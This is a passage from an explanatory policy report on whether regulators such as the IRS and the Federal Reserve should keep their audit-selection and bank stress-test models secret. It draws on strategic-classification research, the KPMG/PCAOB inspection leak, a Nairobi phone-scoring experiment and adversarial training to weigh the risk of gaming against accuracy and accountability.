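They also warn that decision makers have their own interests. An agency may prefer secrecy because it hides mistakes or costs less than building a model that is harder to game. A claim that disclosure would help cheaters therefore deserves some scrutiny, ideally for each input separately.

### When honest people guess wrong

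Secrecy can make a model less accurate, because honest people react to it as well. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a lender that expects applicants to improve their figures artificially. It sets a stricter standard to allow for this, and then keeps the standard secret. The applicants have to guess it from the results of people they know. The price of opacity is

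err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the lender's model and f̂ is the applicants' guess at it. The first term is the share of applicants the lender misjudges when they respond to their guess, and the second is the share it misjudges when they know the model. If the difference is positive, the lender would have made fewer mistakes by publishing the model.

A small example shows how a slightly wrong guess can do a lot of damage. Suppose a single number measures each applicant's creditworthiness, and only those at 0 or above would repay. Raising the number by one point costs an applicant 1 and getting the loan is worth 2, so nobody will raise it by more than two points. The lender therefore sets the pass mark at 2. If applicants know the pass mark, those between 0 and 2 raise their number to 2, and everyone who would repay gets a loan. Applicants below 0 would have to raise their number by more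 than two points, so they don't try, and the lender makes no mistakes.

Now suppose the lender hides the pass mark of 2 and applicants believe it is 1.9. Those between 0 and 1.9 raise their number to 1.9 and stop, and those between 1.9 and 2 think they have already passed. The lender rejects both groups. If the numbers follow a standard bell curve, as in one experiment by Ghalme and colleagues, these groups make up about 48% of all applicants and almost all the creditworthy ones. Guessing too high does far less harm. If applicants believe the pass mark is 2.1, only those between 0 and 0.1 give up, about 4% of all applicants.

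In the experiment, each applicant estimated the rule from a sample of earlier decisions. The price of opacity was around 50 percentage points with very small samples. It fell to about 30 once applicants had seen roughly 100 decisions and stayed there with larger samples, even though their estimates were by then nearly right.

Ghalme and colleagues found smaller effects with 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a US lending platform. They used six items an applicant could alter, such as available credit, and simulated the applicants' responses. When applicants knew the model, it was about as accurate as an ordinary model facing applicants who changed nothing. Accuracy was about nine percentage points lower when applicants had to guess from a few examples, and still about four points lower when each had seen 4,096. With few examples, because of secrecy, about half of the creditworthy applicants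 were denied a loan they would have received if the model had been public. In the simulation, applicants with few contacts on the platform had less to learn from and guessed worse.

Secrecy always makes the lender less accurate if the people whose result changes because they guessed the policy wrong number more than twice the open policy's total errors. All of these people would have got a loan under the open policy, but the secret policy refuses them. Any who didn't deserve a loan are errors of the open policy, so there can't be more of them than its total number of errors. In a group more than twice that size, most people deserved the loan. Secrecy can also make the lender more accurate, when wrong guesses mainly defeat people who should have been refused anyway.

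The lending model fits tax audits only loosely, because a creditworthy applicant has to do something extra to clear the raised pass mark, while an honest taxpayer only has to file a truthful return. If the authority audits that return by mistake, both sides lose time, but the auditor can still find that nothing is wrong. The price of opacity also assumes a lender that prepares for well-informed applicants but faces badly informed ones. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender that could predict the applicants' guesses could allow for them.

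Still, a regulator that hides its model should test it on parties who have guessed wrong about how it works, including honest ones. A taxpayer who mistakenly believes that a legitimate deduction attracts audits may leave it out. The tax authority is unlikely to notice, because it has little reason to look for people who paid too much. Clients of large accounting firms will probably make fewer of these mistakes, because their advisers see more of the authority's decisions.

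### How secrets get out

Outsiders can learn about a secret model from its decisions, even if nobody inside the agency leaks anything. Ghalme and colleagues mention a campaign in Germany that asked the public to donate data to reverse-engineer the secret score of SCHUFA, a credit bureau. A blog post, *What would you do if you were a statistician audited* (2011), credits the statistician Amir Aczel with reverse-engineering the IRS's DIF formula and publishing his results in a 1995 book. This is weak evidence that he succeeded, because nobody outside the IRS can compare his results with the official formula.

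Suppose a party can calculate its own score and knows that the threshold lies within a range of 20 points. Each well-placed filing halves the range, so five filings narrow it to less than one point. That would take a single taxpayer five years, and by then the IRS would have reset the cutoff several times, but an adviser with thousands of clients might need only one season. The other routes to an audit slow both of them down, because an audit may have nothing to do with the DIF score. (Spotting a party that makes such filings on purpose is a separate problem.)

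An opponent with a source inside the agency can skip all this. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects some of each large accounting firm's audits and keeps its selection confidential. In 2015 KPMG, which had done badly in earlier inspections, hired a PCAOB employee, who brought with him the list of KPMG audits due for inspection. He and another former PCAOB employee at KPMG later obtained further lists through a former colleague still at the PCAOB. Senior KPMG staff then had the paperwork for some of the listed audits reviewed and revised after the firm had issued its audit reports.

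KPMG dismissed several partners in 2017, including the head of its US audit practice, and prosecutors charged six people the following year. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle with the SEC, a penalty that also covered cheating by its auditors on internal training exams.

This was gaming in the strict sense, because the inspectors would have seen better files while the audits that investors had relied on were no better. A more sophisticated selection model would not have helped, since nobody at KPMG needed to understand how the PCAOB chose its cases. The weak point was people changing jobs. GAO reports that the IRS's research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI in the first months of 2025, though it does not suggest that any of them revealed anything. The IRS has two systems that monitor users of its computers for suspicious behaviour, but they cannot stop former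 employees from revealing what they remember.

Contractors create a similar risk. About 80% of the IRS's AI uses in June 2025 involved some contracting. According to TIGTA, one contractor wrote the code for both of the newer models for individual returns, under IRS supervision. The IRS spent $3.9 million on contracts for its corporate model and $4.7 million on the latest contract for its large-partnership model, because the division responsible lacked the staff to build that one. The IRS has since taken over the maintenance.

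TIGTA does not say that any of these contractors also advised taxpayers. But the patent office supplier that Engstrom and colleagues described did serve both sides, and large consulting firms often sell both data science and tax advice. Even if nobody at such a firm copied a file, an employee who moved from the government project to a client's could remember which inputs mattered. A regulator can use the contract to ban such moves while it runs and for a set period afterward. The regulator can also have the contractor build the model on old data, and then fit the final weights and set the threshold without the contractor. The contractor would still know the method and the inputs, but not the weights or threshold in use.

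### Which secrets can a regulator replace?

Cryptographers have an old rule for deciding what to keep secret. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Armies can't easily replace a whole captured system, but they can change a key in minutes.

A regulator's thresholds, inspection dates and list of chosen parties are somewhat like cryptographic keys, because the regulator can change them quickly if they leak. The PCAOB, for example, can choose different audits if it learns of a leak in time. A model's weights take longer to replace, although the IRS already refits its newer models to new returns. Inputs are much harder to change. A tax authority can't stop asking about expenses because somebody has discovered that its model uses them, and changing a form may take years. A regulator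 that follows Kerckhoffs's principle would therefore assume that serious opponents already know the inputs and the general method, and would rely on secrecy only for the numbers, dates and names that it can change quickly.

Replacing a model's threshold and weights usually protects it less than replacing the key protects a cipher. A good new key has no connection with the old one, so an enemy who has the old key learns nothing about the new one. A regulator's new threshold will usually be close to the old one, because it has about the same number of auditors as last year. Its new weights will resemble the old ones for as long as people cheat in the same ways. Somebody who learned that last year's cutoff was 735 could aim for 600 this year and would probably be safe from selection by that score. If faking the extra 135 points takes almost no effort or money, replacing the threshold has achieved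 very little.

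## Should bank stress test models be secret or public?

Unlike the IRS, which chose secrecy, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has chosen to make its models public. In October 2025 it published the equations, variables and coefficients of the models it uses to stress-test large banks, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. It had resisted doing so for years, largely because banks could use the details to game the test.

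### From a recession to a capital requirement

In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized its hypothetical recession for 2026, in which US unemployment reaches 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%. Models estimate what each bank would lose on each type of loan and on its trading positions, and how much income it would still earn. These estimates show how far the bank's capital would fall. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer any. The Fed measures it as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more.

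Since 2020 the size of that fall has helped to determine how much capital each bank must hold. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the formula for the "stress capital buffer":

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + planned dividends

The dividends are those for four quarters, again as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank starts at 12%, falls to 9.4% in the scenario and plans dividends worth 0.4%. Its buffer is 3%, which it must hold on top of a fixed minimum. If it has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, each tenth of a percentage point amounts to $500 million of capital. (The buffer can't go below 2.5%, so a bank already at that level gains nothing by looking safer, though it can still take risks that the models miss.)

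A bank that knows how the models work can choose assets whose risk the models understate. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), Fed governor Michael Barr complains that the revised mortgage model leaves out regional variation in losses. Suppose such a model predicts a 5% loss on a certain kind of mortgage everywhere, but the actual loss in a recession would be 8% in some regions. A bank could move $20 billion of lending into those regions from places where the 5% estimate is accurate. Its projected loss would stay at $1 billion while its actual loss in a recession would rise to $1.6 billion, and it would probably collect more interest from the riskier borrowers.

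Checking reported data against an outside source catches a firm that understates its sales, but it would find nothing wrong in this example because every figure the bank reports is true.

### What a bank does when it can't see the model

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams 2020, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2023) studies a bank that chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis. The regulator has only its model's estimate, which tends to be higher for better assets but is often wrong. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society benefits from that choice only if the asset would perform well enough in a crisis.

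A bank that buys the safe asset always passes the test. A bank that buys the risky one passes if the regulator's estimate reaches a pass mark, which the bank knows. Otherwise the regulator makes it switch to the safe asset, and the failure costs the bank c, perhaps through a lower share price. If p is the chance of passing and u is what the bank gains from holding the risky asset, the bank buys it when

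p·u − (1 − p)·c ≥ 0

If the regulator reveals its estimate in advance, the bank's probability of passing, p, is either 1 or 0. The bank can then game the test by buying the asset whenever it will pass, even if it knows that the asset is poor and the model has overrated it. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to judge its chances from what it knows about the asset. A bank considering a poor asset expects to fail and doesn't buy it, but a bank considering a decent one may not buy it either.

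A small example with invented numbers shows how these effects compare. Suppose 300 banks are each considering one risky asset, and 100 of these assets are poor, 100 fair and 100 good. Compared with the safe asset, a risky asset of any quality earns its bank $1 million more if the bank passes the test and $2 million less if it fails, so a bank buys only if its chance of passing is at least two-thirds.

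| Asset | Value to society | Chance of passing a hard test | Chance of passing an easy test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | −$3 million | 10% | 20% |
| Fair | +$1 million | 50% | 75% |
| Good | +$2 million | 90% | 98% |

The total value to society then depends on both the pass mark and the secrecy:

| | Hard test | Easy test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimates revealed | $200 million | $211 million |
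| Estimates secret | $180 million | $271 million |

With the hard test, revealing the estimates is better. Secrecy keeps out ten poor assets that would otherwise pass, which saves $30 million. But it also deters every bank with a fair asset, and 50 of those assets would have passed, so society loses $50 million.

Under the easy test, a fair asset now has a 75% chance of passing, which is enough for its bank to invest, while a poor one has only a 20% chance. The regulator has fixed the underinvestment by lowering the pass mark, without revealing its estimate. Leitner and Williams prove that in their model, a regulator who can set the pass mark freely always does better by hiding its estimate than by revealing it.

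### When telling banks something helps

An easy test deters banks from buying poor assets only if failing is expensive enough. If failing costs just $200,000, a one-in-six chance of passing is enough to make buying a poor asset worthwhile. Every bank then buys under the easy test, and society gets $211 million, the same as if the regulator had revealed everything. A hard, secret test still keeps the poor assets out and brings society $230 million, but it also rejects half of the fair assets.

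The regulator can do better here with partial disclosure. It keeps the easy test and tells each bank whether its estimate is high enough to have passed the hard one. The banks that would have passed the hard test all go ahead, including ten with poor assets, and contribute $200 million. The other banks learn only that their estimates were lower. In this group, banks with poor assets give up because they have only about an 11% chance of passing. Banks with fair and good assets continue and add $41 million, bringing the total to $241 million.

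Leitner and Williams find that partial disclosure can be best when banks have little to fear from failing or are eager to take risks. But the regulator has to stick to its announced policy. If it could change course after seeing an estimate, it would be tempted to send every bank the discouraging message, and banks would soon stop believing it.

Full disclosure can also be better when one pass mark applies to very different banks. In an extreme version of the example, half the banks of each kind can't bear any risk of failing and the other half don't care. Under secrecy, the first half buy nothing and the second half buy everything, so the easy test yields about $106 million, while revealing the estimates yields $211 million. The Fed's position is closer to this than to the case of a single bank, because it applies one framework to 32 firms as different as American Express and JPMorgan Chase.

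The theory is a limited guide to the Fed's choice for two other reasons. A bank that does badly in the real test mainly faces a higher capital requirement, so "an easier test" would mean requiring less capital against the same projected loss. The bank in the theory also has only one risky asset to consider, while real banks can search thousands of assets for those whose risk a model underestimates. Leitner and Williams leave the case of several assets to later research.

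They also question former Fed governor Daniel Tarullo's claim that publishing the models would require materially higher minimum capital to counter gaming. In their model, this is only partly right. When failing has mild consequences for a bank, a secret test may need a higher pass mark than a public one, because secrecy alone does not deter the bank.

### The regulator that had to publish

The United States tried a public stress test before the financial crisis. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee a large share of American mortgages. It used a stress test to set a capital requirement for them, and by law it had to publish the full model. In September 2008 the government had to take control of both companies.

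Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, examined the part of the model that predicted how 30-year fixed-rate mortgages would perform. They found that OFHEO never changed the model's equations or parameters while the rule was in force. Its house price scenario was also too mild. Each problem made the test substantially underestimate the companies' losses and the capital they needed.

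Neither problem required anyone to game the model, and a secret model with equally old parameters and an equally mild scenario would also have failed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may have bought more of the loans whose risk the model underestimated, but researchers can't tell from the underestimate of total losses how much of the error came from those purchases and how much from the model's age. To separate these causes, they would have to check whether the two companies increased their holdings of those loans faster than lenders that OFHEO did not supervise.

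Publication may have contributed to the neglect, because a regulator that must consult on every change has a reason to delay, and the companies had a reason to resist any change that raised their requirement. But officials can neglect a secret model too, and this case involves only one model, used for two companies, with no secret model for comparison. The precedent supports regular revision of stress tests more than it supports the claim that publication leads to gaming.

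### How the Fed came to publish

The Fed has always disclosed some information about its stress tests. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025), Barr recalled that the officials who ran the first test, in 2009, released the scenario, the basic method and each bank's results. From 2019 the Fed also published certain equations and showed how its models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still withheld the full models.

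On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would propose disclosing the models and inviting comments on them. Banks and business groups sued anyway, announcing their lawsuit the next day, according to the Senate Banking Committee. The two sides then asked the court to pause the case. According to PwC's *Our Take* (2025), the Fed said it intended, by 30 September 2025, to disclose the models, propose a process for public comment and revise its rules for designing scenarios. The case stayed on hold until mid-October.

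The Fed's Board approved the proposal on 24 October by six votes to one, with Barr against. It released the model documentation with the proposal, without waiting for comments on whether to disclose it. The Board planned to publish full documentation every year and to ask for comments on the scenarios and on any "material" change to the models. It also asked whether it should write the models into its regulations.

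In February 2026 the Board froze banks' existing buffers until 2027 so it could calculate new ones with models that took the comments into account. It still ran the 2026 test, but the results did not affect capital requirements.

The Board adopted two final rules on 30 September 2026, again by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* describes both as largely similar to the 2025 proposals. The first makes the yearly consultation permanent and sets the models for the 2027 test. The second bases each bank's buffer on the average of its two most recent results, starting in 2028. On 3 December, Hill (2026) reported that the trade groups had told a federal court in Ohio they were dropping their lawsuit.

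One change in the first rule may make the test harder to game. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the Fed will count the larger loss. A bank that arranges its positions to do well in one shock may do badly in the other, but if it knows both in advance, it can prepare for both.

The order of events therefore matters as much as the number of shocks. A bank that sees a draft scenario before the Fed takes a snapshot of its balance sheet has time to adjust the balance sheet to suit the scenario. According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, a Fed official acknowledged this risk but thought that the frozen buffers had reduced it for 2026. That protection ends in 2027. The rules do adjust the test's timetable. Taking the snapshot before releasing the draft would prevent last-minute changes, but a bank could still use the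 published equations all year.

### Predictability, mistakes and accountability

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, welcomed the 2025 proposal but was disappointed that it had taken a lawsuit. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that she criticised the old programme for limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and the lack of a meaningful appeals process.

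Banks have trouble planning if they can't tell how much capital a new line of lending will require. The Federal Reserve argues that openness would help them plan and could lead them to lend more, which fits Leitner and Williams's theory that secrecy can make banks underinvest. The evidence is indirect. Leitner and Williams cite research suggesting that uncertainty about new mortgage rules made banks lend less, but those rules were not part of the stress test.

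The yearly swings are a separate problem, which the Fed could have reduced without publishing anything. It expects the two final rules together to cut year-to-year volatility by about 50%. If a bank's results in different years were independent, averaging two years of results would by itself halve the typical year-to-year change, and the Fed can also do that with a secret model.

Bowman's argument about mistakes is stronger. When the Board froze the buffers, she said that feedback would let it correct deficiencies in the models. A bank can do little more than complain that a result looks too harsh unless it can read the equations and show where the model is wrong about its business. Publication also lets outside economists look for mistakes, and it makes the Fed answerable for choices that can raise a bank's required capital by billions of dollars.

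Barr replies that the corrections will mostly lower the projected losses, because banks will object where a model overstates their losses and keep quiet where it understates them. Suppose a model overstates losses on five kinds of loan and understates them by the same amount on five others, so that the errors cancel out. If banks report only the first five errors and the Fed corrects them, the model becomes more accurate for those loans, but its total is now too low. The Fed can avoid this only if its own staff or independent outsiders look equally hard for errors that understate losses.

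### What Barr thinks will go wrong

Barr expects banks to respond to the published models in several ways. They may buy assets that are riskier than the models estimate, or adjust their balance sheets to look safer around the time of the test. They may also take out temporary hedges that reduce losses in the test scenario but that they couldn't realistically keep in place during a crisis. More predictable tests would also encourage banks to hold less capital above the requirement, so a bank could become weaker without gaming the test.

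According to Barr, the Board acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate how much gaming would lower capital. The Board expects the final rules to leave total capital requirements roughly unchanged, which can happen only if gaming stays small or something else offsets it.

Barr also attributes part of the expected weakening to the revised models themselves. He calculates that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have produced capital ratios about one percentage point higher in 2024 or 2025, or roughly $115 billion. The Board argued that changes to its model of banks' income would largely offset this. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the income model relies on the industry's own estimates, which gives banks a reason to make optimistic ones. Submitting false estimates would be a form of poisoning. The Fed seems to regard the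 income model as unfinished, since it is seeking comment on its noninterest income models, according to Goodwin's legal newsletter *FDIC Proposes Regulations To Provide Parity With National Banks*.

Barr worries as much about slower revision as about gaming. Banks keep inventing products, and a model that the Fed can change only after a long consultation may fall behind them. *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026) presents the frozen buffers as proof that this has already begun. The freeze left capital requirements a year out of date, but it was a transitional measure and is weak evidence of how fast the Fed will revise its models from now on. The Fed also needs comments only on material changes, so the pace of revision will depend heavily on how it interprets "material."

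His most persuasive objection is that the Fed can publish a secret model at any time but can't take back one it has published. It could build a replacement, as a tax authority could refit its weights after a leak, but the new rules would require it to publish the replacement too. That is a good reason to start with partial disclosure and see how banks react. The Fed had been partially disclosing its models since 2019, and a further step, such as publishing every equation but not the coefficients, would have tested the danger at less risk.

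Barr would prefer to weaken the link between the test and the capital requirement. Under his alternative, as PwC describes it, regulation would set standard buffers and the Fed could demand more from particular banks. A bank would then gain much less by gaming the models, even if it knew every equation. But the capital each bank must hold would also depend less on its own risks, and that dependence is the main attraction of the present system.

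### One model for every bank

A bank that games the test can end up short of capital, and if every large bank uses the same published model, they may all run short at once. Barr calls this a "model monoculture". He expects banks to invest less in their own risk management, manage their risks to suit the Fed's models instead, and crowd into assets that those models treat favourably.

Suppose ten banks each use their own model, and each model has a 10% chance of badly underestimating the risk of a certain kind of loan. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least five banks make the mistake is about 0.16%, or one in 600. If all ten use the same model, that chance is 10%. Real models share data and methods, so their errors are never fully independent, but some variety can still make it less likely that many banks make the same mistake.

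Banks can start to crowd into similar loans even when the Fed discloses much less than its full models. Leitner and Williams suggest that the hypothetical portfolios the Fed published from 2019 could have become benchmarks. A bank can predict how such a portfolio will do in the test but not how its own unusual loans will do, so it has a reason to hold a similar portfolio. Banks would then make too many of the same risky loans and too few of the loans they each understand best.

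They are less certain how disclosure affects banks' own models. In their theory, if a bank has to pay to learn how its asset would perform, it does so only when the regulator's estimate is secret. But a bank facing a secret test could instead spend the money on predicting the test, which teaches it nothing about its risks. Publication would at least save that expense. The largest US banks must also keep running their own stress tests, so they can't close the departments that do this, although they can let the results drift towards the Fed's.

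### Looking for gaming from 2027

Researchers can use the 2026 test as a starting point for comparison because doing well in it did not lower banks' capital requirements. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected loan losses of more than $708 billion, including about $200 billion on credit cards, $160 billion on business loans and $75 billion on commercial property. Total capital fell by 1.6 percentage points in the test. Banks had been able to see the models since October 2025 and may have started preparing for 2027, so the comparison should also include earlier years.

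A smaller fall in 2027 would not prove gaming. The change in projected losses has three parts:

change in losses = effect of the new scenario + effect of the new models + effect of the new portfolios

The Fed can isolate the last part by running the 2026 models and scenario on the 2027 portfolios. A drop in projected losses could mean that the portfolios are safer, or only that they produce lower losses in the old models. To find out which, the Fed needs a measure of risk that the banks were not trying to improve, such as an unpublished model or the interest rates that borrowers pay. It would be a bad sign if projected losses fell while the interest rates on the loans rose.

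Researchers can also compare the Fed's projections with the banks' own stress tests. If banks expect to lose 8% on a type of loan and the Fed's model projects 5%, the gap is three points. If banks were gaming the model, the loans with the largest gaps would grow faster after October 2025, and more so at tested banks than at banks too small for the test. Researchers should use gaps from before publication, because the banks' estimates may move towards the Fed's afterwards.

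Detecting temporary changes requires more frequent data. Analysts could compare each bank's assets and hedges on the snapshot date with those a few weeks before and after. Banks in the smallest tested category generally take part only every other year, which allows a comparison much like Zou's with the pollution monitors. If these banks look safer on the snapshot date in test years but not in the years between, they are probably adjusting their balance sheets temporarily for the test.

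If banks' portfolios became more alike, that would support Barr's fear of a monoculture, although this also happens when one kind of lending becomes more profitable. From 2028 researchers will need each year's individual test results, because the averaged buffers will respond more slowly to any change. The Fed holds most of the detailed data, so outsiders will depend on what it releases. A real recession would give the clearest evidence, if losses exceeded the projections most in the kinds of lending that tested banks had expanded since seeing the models.

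## Can a model be trained to withstand manipulation?

A regulator that has to publish its model, or expects it to leak, needs one that still works when parties know it. Researchers have developed two methods for building one. In strategic classification, the regulator predicts how each party will respond to a rule and sets the rule accordingly. In adversarial training, it trains the model on cases that a simulated opponent has altered to mislead the model as much as possible within set limits. Both methods require the regulator to know what parties can change and roughly how hard each change is.

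### Setting a rule with the response in mind

An ordinary model learns from past filings on the assumption that next year's filers will behave like last year's. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, instead treat the problem as a game in which the regulator moves first. It publishes a rule, each party alters its report if that pays, and the regulator applies the rule to the altered reports. To choose the rule, the regulator works through these steps:

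1. Estimate what each possible alteration costs a party and what a good result is worth to it.
2. Take a candidate rule and calculate the report that each party in the past data would submit under it.
3. Apply the rule to those altered reports and count the mistakes, judging each party by its true conduct.
4. Do the same for other candidate rules and adopt the one with the fewest mistakes.

The second step solves the opponent's problem for every party by finding the report x′ that maximizes V · P(x′) − C(x, x′). This is easier here because the parties know the rule, so the chance of escaping with a given report is either 0 or 1. The lender that raised its pass mark from 0 to 2 to allow for applicants' improvements used this method.

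The fourth step is hard because a model with many inputs allows an enormous number of candidate rules. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight explain in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025) that no known algorithm can always find even a nearly optimal rule in a reasonable time. However, Hardt and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for certain kinds of cost.

The method is simple with a single score. Suppose the regulator flags scores of 50 or more, avoiding an audit is worth $10,000 to any firm, and lowering its score by faking costs a firm $1,000 a point. Suppose also that the firms that have underpaid their tax are exactly those whose honest reports would score 50 or more. Firms will fake up to 10 points to avoid an audit. Those with honest scores from 50 up to 60 will therefore escape, and the regulator will catch only those at 60 or above.

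If the regulator lowers the threshold to 40, a firm at 50 or more has to fake over 10 points to escape, which isn't worth the money. The regulator then catches every firm that has underpaid, with the same data and a public threshold.

### What the stricter rule costs honest firms

This improvement costs money for honest firms whose true scores are between 40 and 50. The regulator will now flag them unless they lower their scores too, perhaps by leaving out a legitimate deduction or hiring an adviser to rearrange the accounts. If there are 100 such firms, with true scores spread evenly over that range, they will spend an average of about $5,000 each, or $500,000 in total.

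That assumes honest firms will go to the trouble of avoiding an audit. An audit probably costs an honest firm less than a dishonest one, because the honest firm owes no extra tax. If avoiding an audit is worth only $4,000 to an honest firm, only the firms between 40 and 44 will do it, and the regulator will audit the other 60 without finding any extra tax.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this kind of cost the social burden. They define it as the average cost that people who deserve a good result must bear to get one. In their model, any rule change that makes the institution's decisions more accurate when people game the rule also increases this burden. They also show that the burden can fall most heavily on disadvantaged groups.

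This could happen with tax. Suppose some firms have good advisers and can fake their scores for $500 a point, so they can afford to fake up to 20 points to avoid a $10,000 audit. With the threshold at 40, those with true scores between 50 and 60 escape again. The regulator could catch them by lowering the threshold to 30. But an honest firm at 45 without such an adviser would then accept the audit instead of spending $15,000 to avoid it, while an honest competitor with the same score and a good adviser would avoid it for $7,500.

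A regulator can sometimes do better by using information that is easier for honest parties to supply than for dishonest ones. A firm that really bought supplies can easily ask the supplier to confirm the invoice, while a firm that invented the purchase would need an accomplice. In such cases, Björkegren and colleagues find that a model should tend to give more weight to something people can change, because the change is evidence about who they are.

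### Why not simply retrain?

A regulator could skip the predictions and retrain its model whenever parties adapt, which is close to the periodic reconfiguration that Engstrom and colleagues suggest. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case where this goes badly wrong. In their simulation, a policymaker uses three kinds of behaviour to decide how much each person should receive, and the most informative is also the easiest to change.

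A standard model had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people changed their behaviour in response. Retraining on the altered behaviour shifted weight to other inputs, people adapted again, and the error was about 1,500. The next retraining raised it to about 4,200 again, and after 1,000 rounds the model was still alternating between large and even larger errors. Each new version fitted the previous round's data well, so an agency that checked only those data would have noticed little. A rule that allowed for people's responses from the start had an error of about 7.

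The numbers were chosen to make gaming very damaging. In other cases, repeated retraining does settle on a stable rule, though that rule may be worse. Settling may also take several rounds, which could mean several years for a tax authority.

### An experiment in Nairobi

Many Kenyans borrow through apps that analyse how applicants use their phones. Borrowers have learned to exploit this, and one reportedly used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for months before taking $30,000 in a day. Björkegren and colleagues could not legally lend money themselves, so they built an app that paid people according to their phone use and tested it on 1,557 volunteers in Nairobi.

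They first measured how hard it is to change each kind of behaviour. The app recorded how people normally used their phones, then rewarded them for changing one thing at a time. One offer was 12 shillings, or about 12 US cents, for every incoming call. The researchers assumed that each further change takes more effort than the last, so that a person's response to a reward is

x* = x + β/c

Here x is what the person would do without a reward, β is the reward per action, and c measures how fast the effort rises. The estimates of c, in cents, were about 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, so a reward of one cent should produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. People near the top of the range for gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those near the bottom.

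In the second stage the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people whose phone use resembled, for example, a high earner's. It scored some people with a standard model, trained on normal behaviour, and others with a robust model, fitted to the behaviour the researchers expected once people responded to the reward. The app randomly either hid the formula or disclosed it along with a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn.

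The two income models were fairly similar. The standard one paid 0.63 cents for each call a person made and took off 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust one paid 0.54 cents a call and took off only 0.11 cents a text. It also used evening texts instead of texts received, because evening texts are somewhat harder to manipulate.

The researchers compared what the app paid with what it should have paid, given people's real characteristics. The typical errors, pooled over all the characteristics they tested, were:

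| | Standard model | Robust model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected if nobody games | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When the formula was hidden, the difference between the standard and robust models was small enough to be due to chance. Disclosing the standard model raised its error by 23%. The disclosed robust model's error was 9.3% above that of the hidden standard model, so robust training removed about 59% of the increase in error from disclosure. (An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), gave about 8% instead of 9.3%.) The estimates are imprecise, with a standard error of 19 percentage points on the 59%.

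Secrecy helped partly because people guessed badly about how to raise their payments. When they didn't know the formula, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that reduced the payment, but when they did, 75% went in the direction that increased it. For a regulator, robust training therefore seems to be a precaution that makes little difference while the formula stays secret and limits the damage when it gets out.

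The researchers' model overestimated the damage from gaming. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard model, but the actual error was $4.64. A regulator that made the same mistake would set a stricter rule than it needed and put an extra burden on honest parties.

This is the most direct evidence that the method works on real people, but the study differs from a tax audit in several ways. Participants could earn at most about $10 a week, and each formula used no more than three kinds of behaviour so that people could read it on a small screen. Phone use also explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence. A firm with millions at stake and professional advisers might respond much more skilfully.

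A tax authority also can't pay firms to fake their returns to find out how hard it is. Surveys may be a partial substitute. In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimated the effort from hypothetical questions, and the absolute figures were far off, at 3.8 for sending texts instead of 0.035. Still, a robust model for income based on the survey had a predicted error of $3.64 when disclosed, close to the $3.59 for one based on the experiment and better than the $3.88 for the standard model. For intelligence, the survey-based model was no improvement. A tax authority could also look at how firms responded to a known threshold in the past, such as the Spanish firms' reductions in reported revenue.

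### Training on the worst case

Researchers developed adversarial training largely for image recognition. The regulator does not need to know what an audit is worth to each party. It sets limits on what an opponent could alter and trains the model to do as well as possible against the worst alteration within them:

min over θ of the average, over all cases, of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

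Here θ stands for the model's weights and f_θ(x′) is its answer for the altered filing x′. The correct answer is y, and A(x) is the set of allowed alterations of the original filing x. L is the loss, a number that is larger the more wrong the answer is. The training loop goes back and forth between the two parts of the formula:

1. Take a batch of past cases whose correct answers the regulator knows.
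2. For each case that has a reason to hide, search A(x) for the alteration that raises the model's loss most.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered cases, keeping the original correct answers.
4. Repeat with a new batch, so that the simulated opponent now attacks the updated model.

Suppose a tax model uses two warning signs, unusual expenses and mismatches with suppliers' records. Dishonest firms score on average 20 points higher than honest ones on expenses, but they can remove 18 of those points by moving costs to other headings. They score only 10 points higher on mismatches but can remove just 2. An ordinary model relies mainly on expenses. Adversarial training shifts most of the weight to mismatches, because the difference after the worst alteration is 8 points for mismatches and 2 for expenses. If no firm manipulates its figures that year, the new model will usually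 make more mistakes than the old one, because it gives less weight to expenses, the more informative sign.

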